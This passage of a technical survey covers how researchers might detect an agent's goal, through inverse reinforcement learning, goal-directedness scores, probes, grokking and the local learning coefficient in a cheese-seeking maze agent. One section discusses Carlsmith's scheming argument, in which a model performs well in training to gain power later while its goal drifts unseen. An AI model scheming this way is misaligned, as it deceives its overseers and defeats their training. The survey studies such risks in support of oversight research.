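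If the data contain no case where two goals lead to different behaviour, any method that uses only behaviour, even an automatic one, may be unable to tell the goals apart. For example, if the cheese is always in the corner, learning by confusion, clustering and autoencoders would all receive the same trajectories from a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking one. The networks themselves might still differ, which is the main reason to look inside them.

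Training usually runs for far more than 100 episodes, so it will include some distinguishing cases, but they may have little effect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training mazes are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it can stop at this one whenever α ≤ ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can do badly in a new setting where distinguishing mazes are common.

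The theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible, not which near-optimal policy training will favour. In their experiments, though, policies from standard training did misgeneralize in this environment until about 10 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing. They also prove that an ideal adversary, which always picks the mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best return, would prevent misgeneralization. This requires access to distinguishing mazes and a reward that is correct in them.

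### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward function it maximises. Ng and Russell analysed the simplest case, in which an observer knows the environment and sees the agent's complete, optimal policy π. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, P_π the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a the same matrix for an agent that always takes action a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

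(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore means that the agent cannot gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

Observing a policy thus gives a set of inequalities, which many rewards can satisfy. Suppose there are two cells, A and B, and in each the mouse can stay or switch. If it always goes to B and stays there, its policy is optimal exactly when R(B) ≥ R(A). Setting (R(A), R(B)) to (0, 1), (5, 6) or (−3, 10) satisfies this condition, and so does (0, 0), since an agent with no preferences may do anything.

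Amin and Singh distinguish harmless ambiguity about rewards from ambiguity that matters. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, never changes the optimal policy in any environment. The first three rewards in the example are therefore equivalent, and someone searching for a goal variable doesn't need to tell them apart. The ambiguity matters when two rewards fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent that always takes the shortest route to a cell x may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a cell y that it passes on the way. The cheese and the corner are another example.

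*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses both this ambiguity and a second problem. Inferring a reward requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions, such as that it acts optimally, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward.

### What chosen environments can recover

Amin and Singh also prove that an experimenter with complete control over where each action leads can recover the reward, up to its units:

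1. Pair up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so its choice shows which state it values more. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state.
2. Repeat until one state remains, then find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best state with probability 1 − p.
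4. Narrow down the value of p at which the agent is indifferent. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the state in question is worth 1 − p.

The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the allowed error. For 121 cells and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could change a 10-by-10 grid only by building walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best inference method they tried misjudged the value of at least one cell by more than 5. Using several mazes narrows the possibilities. They prove that picking the most informative maze each time takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

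The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The agent must observe everything, maximise utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list these assumptions and consider them unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. Perfect generalisation is probably the hardest to accept here, because a trained network may fail in a maze whose actions work in an unfamiliar way, and its choices would then reveal little about its goal.

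### The same goal with different beliefs

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of cause and effect. They also assume the agent is grounded, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

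In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments and wants a good outcome as often as possible. It learns from patients of whom 40 per cent have improved blood pressure. The system then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them improved blood pressure. Two internal models fit the training data equally well:

| | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
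|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models reproduce the observed frequency of every combination of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment. They differ on the other 60 per cent of patients because the data do not show how those patients would respond if their blood pressure improved. A system with the first model would give the new patients treatment 1, and a system with the second would give them treatment 0.

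Bellot and colleagues calculate how much such models can differ. In this example, the expected advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 for the new patients could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer cannot rule out either choice. This range is 1.2 wide, twice the share of training patients without improved blood pressure. If that share had been 5 per cent, the width would have been 0.1, and behaviour in training would have been a much better guide.

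A change in an agent's beliefs can look like a change in its goals. A mouse that cannot see the cheese may run to the corner because it wants to be there, or because it wants cheese and expects to find some there. So a goal variable would have to change when the agent's preferences change and stay the same when only its expectations do.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly an agent's behaviour supports the claim that it has a given goal. The paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified when this helps predict its behaviour. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing.

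For a single decision among k actions, they consider a family of imperfect agents that choose an action with expected utility u with probability proportional to e^(βu). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent becomes more reliable. Writing π_β for such an agent's probabilities, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(action) − ln(1/k)]

where E is the average over the real agent's behaviour. For a series of decisions, the terms inside the brackets add up.

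Suppose a mouse must go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, for an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, but a mouse that always avoids it gets the same score, because MEG measures how predictable the behaviour is.

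Rescaling the utility function does not change the score, and the score is zero for anything the agent cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with a cliff and a target area. As the target area grew, an optimal agent's score for reaching it fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score stayed high when the algorithm could search for a utility function instead of being given one. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that counted only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

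The MEG score for a goal depends on the data, as the cheese and corner example shows. If a mouse always goes left, where the left side counts as the corner, and the cheese is there 99 per cent of the time, the score is 0.69 for the corner goal and 0.64 for the cheese goal. If the cheese is always on the left, both scores are 0.69. If it is equally likely to be on either side, the cheese score falls to zero, although the mouse has not changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions tested, and suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

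The MEG score also depends on which variables the goal can be defined over. If the goal can be any function of the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Leaving out a variable that the agent's goal depends on can make the score misleadingly low. A search based on MEG would therefore find only goals defined over the variables that researchers had chosen to measure.

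### Whether goals are inside the network

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internals might overcome some of these limits, since it could reveal which variables the network is trying to affect. This assumes that a goal is an internal state that researchers can locate. If that assumption holds, there is a specific goal variable to find, and researchers can test candidates by intervening on them.

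Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject this assumption, which they describe as the prevailing view, and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They object that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and behaviour that fits one description will often fit the others. They add that different systems, or different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe trained on one may not work on another. Finally, a goal may depend partly on the environment. A mouse that detects only yellowness can be searching for cheese if the yellow things around it are cheese, even though nothing inside it represents cheese.

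Rajcic and Søgaard tested the internal approach by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights, and these did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against internal goals, because sorting points into classes is not much like pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the classifiers' limitations might explain the failure. Raw weights are a difficult input because each network orders its units differently. The networks' answers on a fixed set of test points would probably have separated the tasks easily.

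The objection about detail is stronger, but it does not rule out every useful goal variable. If researchers can move the cheese, they can tell whether the mouse seeks the cheese or the corner, even if nobody can say whether it wants this cheese or cheese in general. A goal variable could therefore be objective relative to a stated set of alternatives and tests. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of interacting agents, which need no internal goal.

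Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural tests with probes. They argue that behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent may fail when it lacks the ability to reach its goal, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well when that is useful to it. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to navigate grids to a target square. Its behaviour did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grids, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to a particular layout.

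The agent's behaviour towards a useless key was harder to interpret. When a grid contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short, it collected a key lying on one of them in 67 per cent of runs. Comparing the agent with the optimal policy would not reveal this preference, because both routes are optimal. The agent might have a weak second goal of collecting the key, or just a habit of picking up keys. Arghal and colleagues could also decode rough information about the target's location from the model's activations, but a model can encode that location without having the goal of reaching it.

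If the internal view is right, one variable may exist, though it could differ between networks. On Rajcic and Søgaard's view, researchers can at best find a variable useful for a chosen set of alternatives, so two teams that chose different sets could correctly report different variables.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

Part of this disagreement may come from using "goal" for two different things. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics, where an active sentence and its passive version have different syntax but the same meaning. The syntax of a goal is the form in which an agent represents it, such as a reward function. Its semantics is what that representation expresses, such as a ranking of policies from best to worst.

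Different reward functions can have the same best policy. Suppose one mouse gets a reward only for reaching the cheese, while another also gains a little for each step towards it and loses a little for each step away. If Φ(s) measures how close state s is to the cheese, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. When these extra rewards are discounted and summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the best policy is the same for both mice. Without the penalty for moving away, the second mouse could keep collecting reward by stepping back and forth.

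The form of the reward function also limits which goals an agent can represent. Abel and Ho describe a theorem that no standard reward function, which depends only on the agent's current situation, can express certain sets of acceptable policies. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right button, and the goal is to press left in both rooms or right in both rooms. A standard reward gives each policy a total of the form f + g, where f depends only on the button pressed in the first room and g only on the button pressed in the second. The two acceptable policies then have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both score higher than both of the others. A search that assumes every goal is a standard reward function would miss this goal.

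Researchers looking for a goal variable must decide whether they want to detect changes in a network's preferences or in how it represents them. An unsupervised method might detect a sharp transition when a network reorganises how it represents a goal, even though its preferences stay the same. Two training runs could also produce the same preferences in different forms, with no single internal quantity in common. The definition used so far concerns meaning, since it requires a goal variable to change when the objective changes, but researchers can only measure the variable through its form in a particular network.

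### Whether goals crystallise

The case for a single goal variable is strongest if a network keeps its goal separate from its abilities. Arguments about scheming, in which a model performs well in training in order to gain power later, use a related idea. The crystallisation hypothesis holds that a model's goals stop changing once it starts scheming. Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Scheming AIs* that the argument treats the model as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-achieving engine". On this view, once the goal leads the model to seek as much training reward as it can, changing the goal would only make performance worse, so training improves the engine and leaves the goal unchanged.

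If this is right, a goal variable would change early in training and then stay fixed while the model's abilities continued to improve. Researchers could look for this distinctive pattern across checkpoints.

Carlsmith doubts that goals and abilities are so separate. In Carlsmith's thought experiment, an altruist agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. A machine adjusts the altruist's brain after every brick, reinforcing whatever led to good stacking. The altruist tries as hard as possible from the start, so only the stacking skill should change if the crystallisation hypothesis is right. Carlsmith thinks it more likely that the altruist would come to love well-stacked bricks, because the habits and patterns of attention behind a skill are also part of what someone values. The thought experiment isn't evidence about networks, but it shows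 that the hypothesis assumes training can improve a skill without changing goals.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) give another reason to doubt the separation in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. They propose that an agent's goal also determines how it divides up the world. Someone who only wants to reach a park can treat every route as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee must distinguish the routes that pass a café. On this view, changing an agent's goal would change how it describes its situation as well as what it prefers. Researchers might then find the change spread across many internal features, with no single direction representing the goal.

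Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a further objection, which applies even if a goal slot exists. Many different goals would give a scheming model the same reason to perform well in training. A model with a goal of making paperclips after training would seek the same reward during training as one with a goal of making staples, so the training signal would not keep the goal fixed. The goal could drift from paperclips to staples without any loss of performance, and the model's behaviour in training might never reveal the change.

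## Sudden changes in training and the quantities that track them

If a network's goal can drift without any loss of performance, researchers have to look for the change inside the network by comparing checkpoints. So far, this method has worked best for tracking changes in abilities. The closest study of goals follows a small agent that first runs to a corner and later learns to run to a piece of cheese.

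### Grokking and progress measures

Grokking, the delayed generalisation that Bi and colleagues studied, is probably the best-understood sudden change in training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. Accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100 per cent, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

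They then worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It converts each input number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which place the number on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is a frequency.
2. It combines the two inputs using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.
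4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from the wrong ones, since the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and every wrong answer less than 2.6.

Removing the five frequencies cut performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the five frequencies determine the network's answers.

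Nanda and colleagues then measured the loss at earlier checkpoints in two ways, with only the five frequencies kept (restricted loss) and with those five removed (excluded loss). Both changed steadily before the test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs and then built the general mechanism. Finally, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, eroded the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped during this last stage, after the general mechanism had formed.

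Barez and colleagues describe a related explanation, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. It correctly predicted that some networks would revert to memorising and others would generalise only partly.

Barez and colleagues also note that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier points in training. So Nanda and colleagues' measures could not have warned of the jump the first time it happened. To build a similar measure for a goal, researchers would first have to find out how a trained agent implements that goal.

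### Jumps that come from the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that such jumps in ability may come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that accuracy can jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly.

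*Brain in a Vat* (2023) uses the function xⁿ to show how a model's score can rise sharply without any sudden change inside the model. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all 20 are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80 to 90 to 95 to 99 per cent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 1 to 12 to 36 to 82 per cent.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth metric can fail to measure the ability in question. One of its examples is the Brier score, the squared error of a model's probabilities, where lower is better. On questions with four options, each equally likely to be right, a model that always gives option A a probability of 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each has an average score of 1.02. A model that always gives every option 25 per cent gets a better score,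 0.75, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 study also found that abilities appear once the pre-training loss falls to a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when continuous metrics are used.

The overall loss can also fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers found such jumps by separating the loss by type of example.

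Grokking is not just an artefact of measuring accuracy, because the test loss, which is continuous, also stays high for a long time and then falls sharply. Yet the restricted loss changes gradually over the same period. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that looks sudden on one metric and gradual on another should count as emergent. The search for a goal variable does not depend on the answer, since a variable that changes gradually would be just as useful. The practical risk is that a metric makes a gradual change look like a jump, as could happen with a score that counts only agents that reach the cheese in every test maze.

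### The local learning coefficient

The restricted and excluded losses apply only to networks that add in this particular way, but researchers can estimate a network's local learning coefficient (LLC) without knowing how the network works. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, define it through a volume. Start at a minimum of the loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

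V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the LLC. Two examples with two weights show what it measures:

- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect. The settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½.

In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, λ = d/2. In neural networks, λ is smaller because many changes to the weights make little difference. A low LLC therefore indicates a simple solution, meaning one that needs few precisely set weights.

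Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Instead, researchers make many randomly perturbed copies of the trained network, while pulling the copies back towards low loss and towards the original weights. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the copies − loss of the original)

where nβ sets how strongly the loss restrains the perturbations. With nβ = 1,000, an LLC of 100 means that the copies' loss is 0.1 higher on average.

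These estimates are more trustworthy for comparisons than as absolute values. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, checked them on simple models with known answers. For a linear network with 100 inputs, they followed the theoretical curve but were about 11 per cent too low at its peak. For polynomials, they fell below d/2. The more likely reason is that, on a restricted range of inputs, high powers affect the loss too little for the estimator to detect them. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients can give the same function on such a range, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

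### A switch between two solutions

The LLC appears in Watanabe's formula for predicting which solution a Bayesian learner favours. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the network's weights and updates these probabilities (the posterior) as data arrive. Elliott and colleagues extended the formula to reinforcement learning, where the data are n episodes and the regret G replaces the loss. Regret is the best achievable expected return minus the return the policy earns. After n episodes, each setting's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nG).

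Now consider a region around a minimum with regret G. Settings whose regret is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute little, and by the definition of the LLC the others fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nG) n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives its free energy:

F ≈ nG + λ ln n

The posterior concentrates where F is lowest. Suppose solution 1 is simple but poor and solution 2 is complex but better. Let δG = G₁ − G₂ and δλ = λ₂ − λ₁, both positive. Then

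F₁ − F₂ = nδG − δλ ln n

For small n the complexity term is larger and the posterior favours the simple solution. The regret term grows faster, and the preference switches at a critical number of episodes n*, where

n*/ln n* = δλ/δG

If δλ = 10 and δG = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. Because probabilities depend exponentially on F, the switch is sharp:

| Episodes | Odds |
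|---|---|
| 8,000 | 19,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 9,000 | 3 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 10,000 | 2,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

This change is closer to a physical phase transition than most sudden changes in machine learning are. The number of episodes acts as a control parameter, like temperature in the magnet. The magnet's free energy reflects a tradeoff between low energy and the number of available configurations.

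The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the prior, which can delay or eliminate the switch. In the example, a prior that made the simple region 150 times more likely would delay the switch by about 560 episodes. Elliott and colleagues prove the formula for cases such as a deterministic environment in which the network can represent an optimal policy. For policies that are only locally optimal, which may include running to the corner, the proof needs another condition that researchers must check case by case.

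### From the formula to gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves a single set of weights along a path. It can stay at a poor solution long after a Bayesian learner would have left, because no easy path leads away.

There are reasons to expect some connection between sudden changes in training and Bayesian switches. Cullen and colleagues point to earlier work showing that noisy gradient descent with a constant step size often behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior. Elliott and colleagues adopt a hypothesis from Chen and colleagues that each sudden change in training has a Bayesian switch behind it. A comment on *Announcing Timaeus*, a post introducing the research group behind much of this work, argues that with enough data the only real requirement for such a switch is that the later solution has the higher LLC, but that this will be hard to prove.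 The hypothesis still makes the testable prediction that the LLC should rise when the loss or regret suddenly falls. Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues had already used the LLC to divide a language model's training into stages in *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*.

Grokking shows a different pattern. Cullen and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and found that the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as the networks generalised. This is compatible with the formula, because the memorising and generalising solutions both have almost no training loss. The first term of F is therefore nearly the same for both, and the solution with the lower LLC has the lower free energy. Here the formula predicts which solution the posterior favours, but not when gradient descent will reach it.

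The measured curves support this account better than the theoretical values that Cullen and colleagues derive. For their network of 1,024 hidden units, the theoretical value is about 81,000 for the generalising solution and at most about 27,000 for the memorising one, whereas the account predicts that the generalising solution has the lower value. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising one assumes a fixed first layer and the generalising one assumes weights with no special structure.

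Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to grok. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and among these the relationship was weak. In a second experiment, with 60 very small networks, the slope of the fitted line changed sign depending on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. The change in free energy may be the wrong quantity to test, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier along the way. Lakkapragada proposes estimating such barriers next.

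The LLC's connection to generalisation is also mostly empirical. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that the existing theory covers only Bayesian learning and the global version of the coefficient.

### An agent that changes what it heads for

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on the open grid with the mouse and the cheese. Their network takes the whole grid as input and outputs probabilities for the four possible moves. It has 15 convolutional layers followed by a small fully connected part. They trained it with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes moves more likely when they lead to reward. There are only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

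They varied the mixing parameter a (the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese) and the discount factor γ. Reaching the cheese in T steps earns γ^(T−1). With a = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, training usually passed through three phases:

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the top left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
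| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

In phase 1 the mouse still reaches the corner because the walls stop it, but it wastes moves bumping into them. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, as predicted. The averages come from 25 runs with different random seeds.

Elliott and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations for the LLC. It was not just a rescaled version of the regret, since the three phases did not lie on a straight line in a plot of one against the other (p ≈ 0.0001 across 23 runs). It also did not follow the overall size of the weights, which grew steadily without steps.

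They then trained 14 or 15 agents at each of 12 combinations of a and γ. A larger γ makes wasted moves cheaper, so agents stayed in phase 1 for longer. The number of training steps between entering phase 1 and entering phase 2 was close to

−180 + 688a + 15/(1 − γ)

which explained 99 per cent of the variation. At a = 0.6, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.98 increases the predicted number from about 740 to about 990. With γ = 0.99 and a at 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped phase 2 and went straight to seeking the cheese. An agent trained with a = 0 learns only to seek the corner, and one trained with a = 1 has no reason to favour it.

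This is the closest controlled study of an agent changing what it heads for. The direction of the LLC's change supports the theory, but the theory does not account for the timing. A phase 2 agent misses the cheese in 42.5 per cent of episodes at a = 0.6, which lowers its expected return by about 0.37. With a difference in LLC of about 203, the formula puts the switch at roughly 4,600 episodes. The agents see that many early in training, because each step uses a whole batch of episodes. Yet *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same agent, found that only 35 per cent of 105 runs had reached phase 3 by step 5,000. The figure of 4,600 is rough because it also depends on how strongly each episode updates the posterior, which the theory does not specify.

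The formula is more useful for comparing environments. If the cheese were placed randomly in 1 per cent of episodes instead of 60 per cent, δG would be 60 times smaller and, with the same difference in LLC, n* would rise about ninetyfold, to roughly 420,000. This fits Abdel Sadek and colleagues' finding that agents misgeneralize when distinguishing mazes are rare.

Elliott and colleagues draw a similar lesson for AI alignment. In their example run, stopping at step 2,000 would have left an agent that sought the corner, even though it had been rewarded for cheese throughout. They suggest that simple but worse solutions could also explain why reward models favour long answers, and could lead agents trained in many environments to acquire resources by default. The grid experiment does not test these conjectures.

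### Complexity does not identify the target

Elliott and colleagues defined the phases by hand, writing down each policy in advance. They counted an agent as being in a phase when the distance between its move probabilities and that phase's policy was no more than 15 per cent of the maximum. The measured gap between phases 2 and 3 was fairly stable for thresholds from 8 to 16 per cent, but at higher thresholds the method detected phase 2 too early. Some runs showed an additional phase, in which the agent behaved optimally only when the cheese was on one side of it. Curves of regret and LLC could have revealed the stages without these definitions, but not that the stages involved a corner and a piece of cheese.

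The LLC is a single measure of complexity and has no direction. It would presumably have risen in much the same way if the training episodes had favoured the bottom right corner. The energy of the Ising magnet likewise does not distinguish up from down.

Even as an indicator of the phase, the LLC is imprecise. A network with an LLC of 200 would be about one and a half standard deviations from the averages of both phase 2 and phase 3. The LLC also drifted down during phase 3 while the policy hardly changed, although a goal variable should stay the same as long as the objective does. In ten runs from the follow-up, the LLC's rank correlation with the training step during this phase averaged −0.99.

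It is also unclear whether the second transition was a change of goal. A phase 2 agent goes through the cheese whenever a path up and to the left allows it. It could be a corner-seeker with a secondary interest in cheese, or a cheese-seeker that has not yet learnt to move right or down. If it is a cheese-seeker, the transition gave it the ability to move in those directions without changing its goal.

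Distinguishing episodes were common in these experiments, so anyone watching the agents could have seen the transition. In an appendix, Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC again using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where phase 2 and phase 3 agents both behave optimally. The transition often still appeared, as a spike in the LLC or a sudden change in its slope. An internal measure can therefore detect a change that behaviour in the same episodes does not reveal. These estimates varied much more within and between runs, so they cannot yet reliably detect the transition.

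### Measuring which episodes matter

To recover some of the information lost in a single number, Elliott and colleagues' follow-up study first estimated a separate LLC for each part of the network. In phase 1, when the agent ignores its surroundings, the last two layers accounted for most of the complexity. In phase 2, the convolutional layers accounted for most of it as the agent began to use the positions of the mouse and the cheese.

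They then calculated susceptibilities, which measure how much the LLC of one part of the network changes when a particular starting state becomes slightly more common in training. The value is positive if the state adds complexity to that part and negative if it reduces complexity. Each starting state has one value for each of six parts, so researchers can plot the states as a cloud of points.

In phase 1, an unexpected group of states stood out, in which the cheese was next to the corner along one wall and the mouse started on the other wall. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these states helped cause the transition to phase 3, and tested this by removing them from training.

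| Training data | Runs in phase 3 by step 5,000 | Runs in phase 3 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 35% | 91% |
| Without the unusual states | 18% | 67% |
| Without matching states at the opposite corner | 37% | 89% |

The susceptibilities pointed to important training data before the agent's behaviour depended on its surroundings. These states may matter because an agent that runs to the corner ends up one step from the cheese, so a single stray move earns a reward and teaches it to move right or down. Someone who thought carefully about the environment might have predicted this, but the susceptibilities revealed it without that reasoning.

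At the start of phase 3, the states split into two groups, those in which the old corner-seeking policy already reached the cheese and those in which it did not. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simpler routine for the first group and added a more complex one for the second. The groups gradually merged as the LLC fell.

Similar groups appeared in agents that always trained with randomly placed cheese and so had no corner-seeking phase. In 79 per cent of 101 runs, the network treated one or two directions differently from the others. Which directions these were varied between runs and depended mainly on the starting weights. Elliott and colleagues compare this to spontaneous symmetry breaking, as when a cooling magnet ends up pointing one way or the other. All these agents still went straight to the cheese, so an automatic search across training runs could easily misclassify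 this internal difference as a difference in objective.

To check that the groups affected the agents' computations, they recorded how the activations changed when the cheese moved to the opposite side of the mouse, then added increasing multiples of this change until the agent stopped heading for the cheese. In a late layer, overriding the directions that the susceptibilities had singled out took a larger multiple in 76 per cent of 79 runs.

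Other results fit less well. How hard each direction was to override varied less in agents that had passed through phase 2 than in those that had skipped it, though it should have varied more if agents kept the old corner-seeking routine. The differences between directions also persisted late in phase 3, when the complexity measures had fallen and the network was supposedly becoming more uniform.

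Elliott and colleagues also asked whether a finished network retains a record of its earlier phases. At the end of training, the susceptibilities of agents that had visited phase 2, the corner-seeking phase, differed clearly from those of agents that had skipped it. But these agents also tended to reach phase 3 later, which left less time for the two groups' susceptibilities to converge. When the researchers compared all the agents 6,000 steps after they entered phase 3, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Most of the difference at the end of training reflected how recently the agents had left phase 2.

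## Probes trained to find goals and plans inside agents

Complexity measures can show that an agent changed without showing what goal it now pursues. To train a probe, researchers first choose a quantity, such as the position of the cheese. They then label many examples with its value and train a small classifier to predict that value from the network's activations. Probing is the counterpart of supervised phase classification, and a high score for the classifier can mislead in the same way.

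A probe trained on an agent could recover three things that are easy to confuse:

| What the probe recovers | Example for the mouse |
|---|---|
| Where the target object is | The cheese is in row 3, column 7 |
| What the agent will do next | The mouse will turn left at the junction |
| What the agent is trying to achieve | The mouse is after the cheese, not the corner |

Only the last of these would be a goal variable, because the position of the cheese and the next move vary from maze to maze even if the mouse's objective never changes.

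### How a linear probe works

Let g be the list of activations that a network computes for one input. A linear probe gives each possible label k a score, w_k·g + b_k, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(k) = e^(w_k·g + b_k) / Σⱼ e^(w_j·g + b_j)

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constants b but does not change the network. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, which is a single weighted sum of activations. Magnetisation is likewise a weighted sum of spins, so a good two-label probe provides a candidate order parameter of the same form. It also provides a direction in activation space along which researchers can shift the activations.

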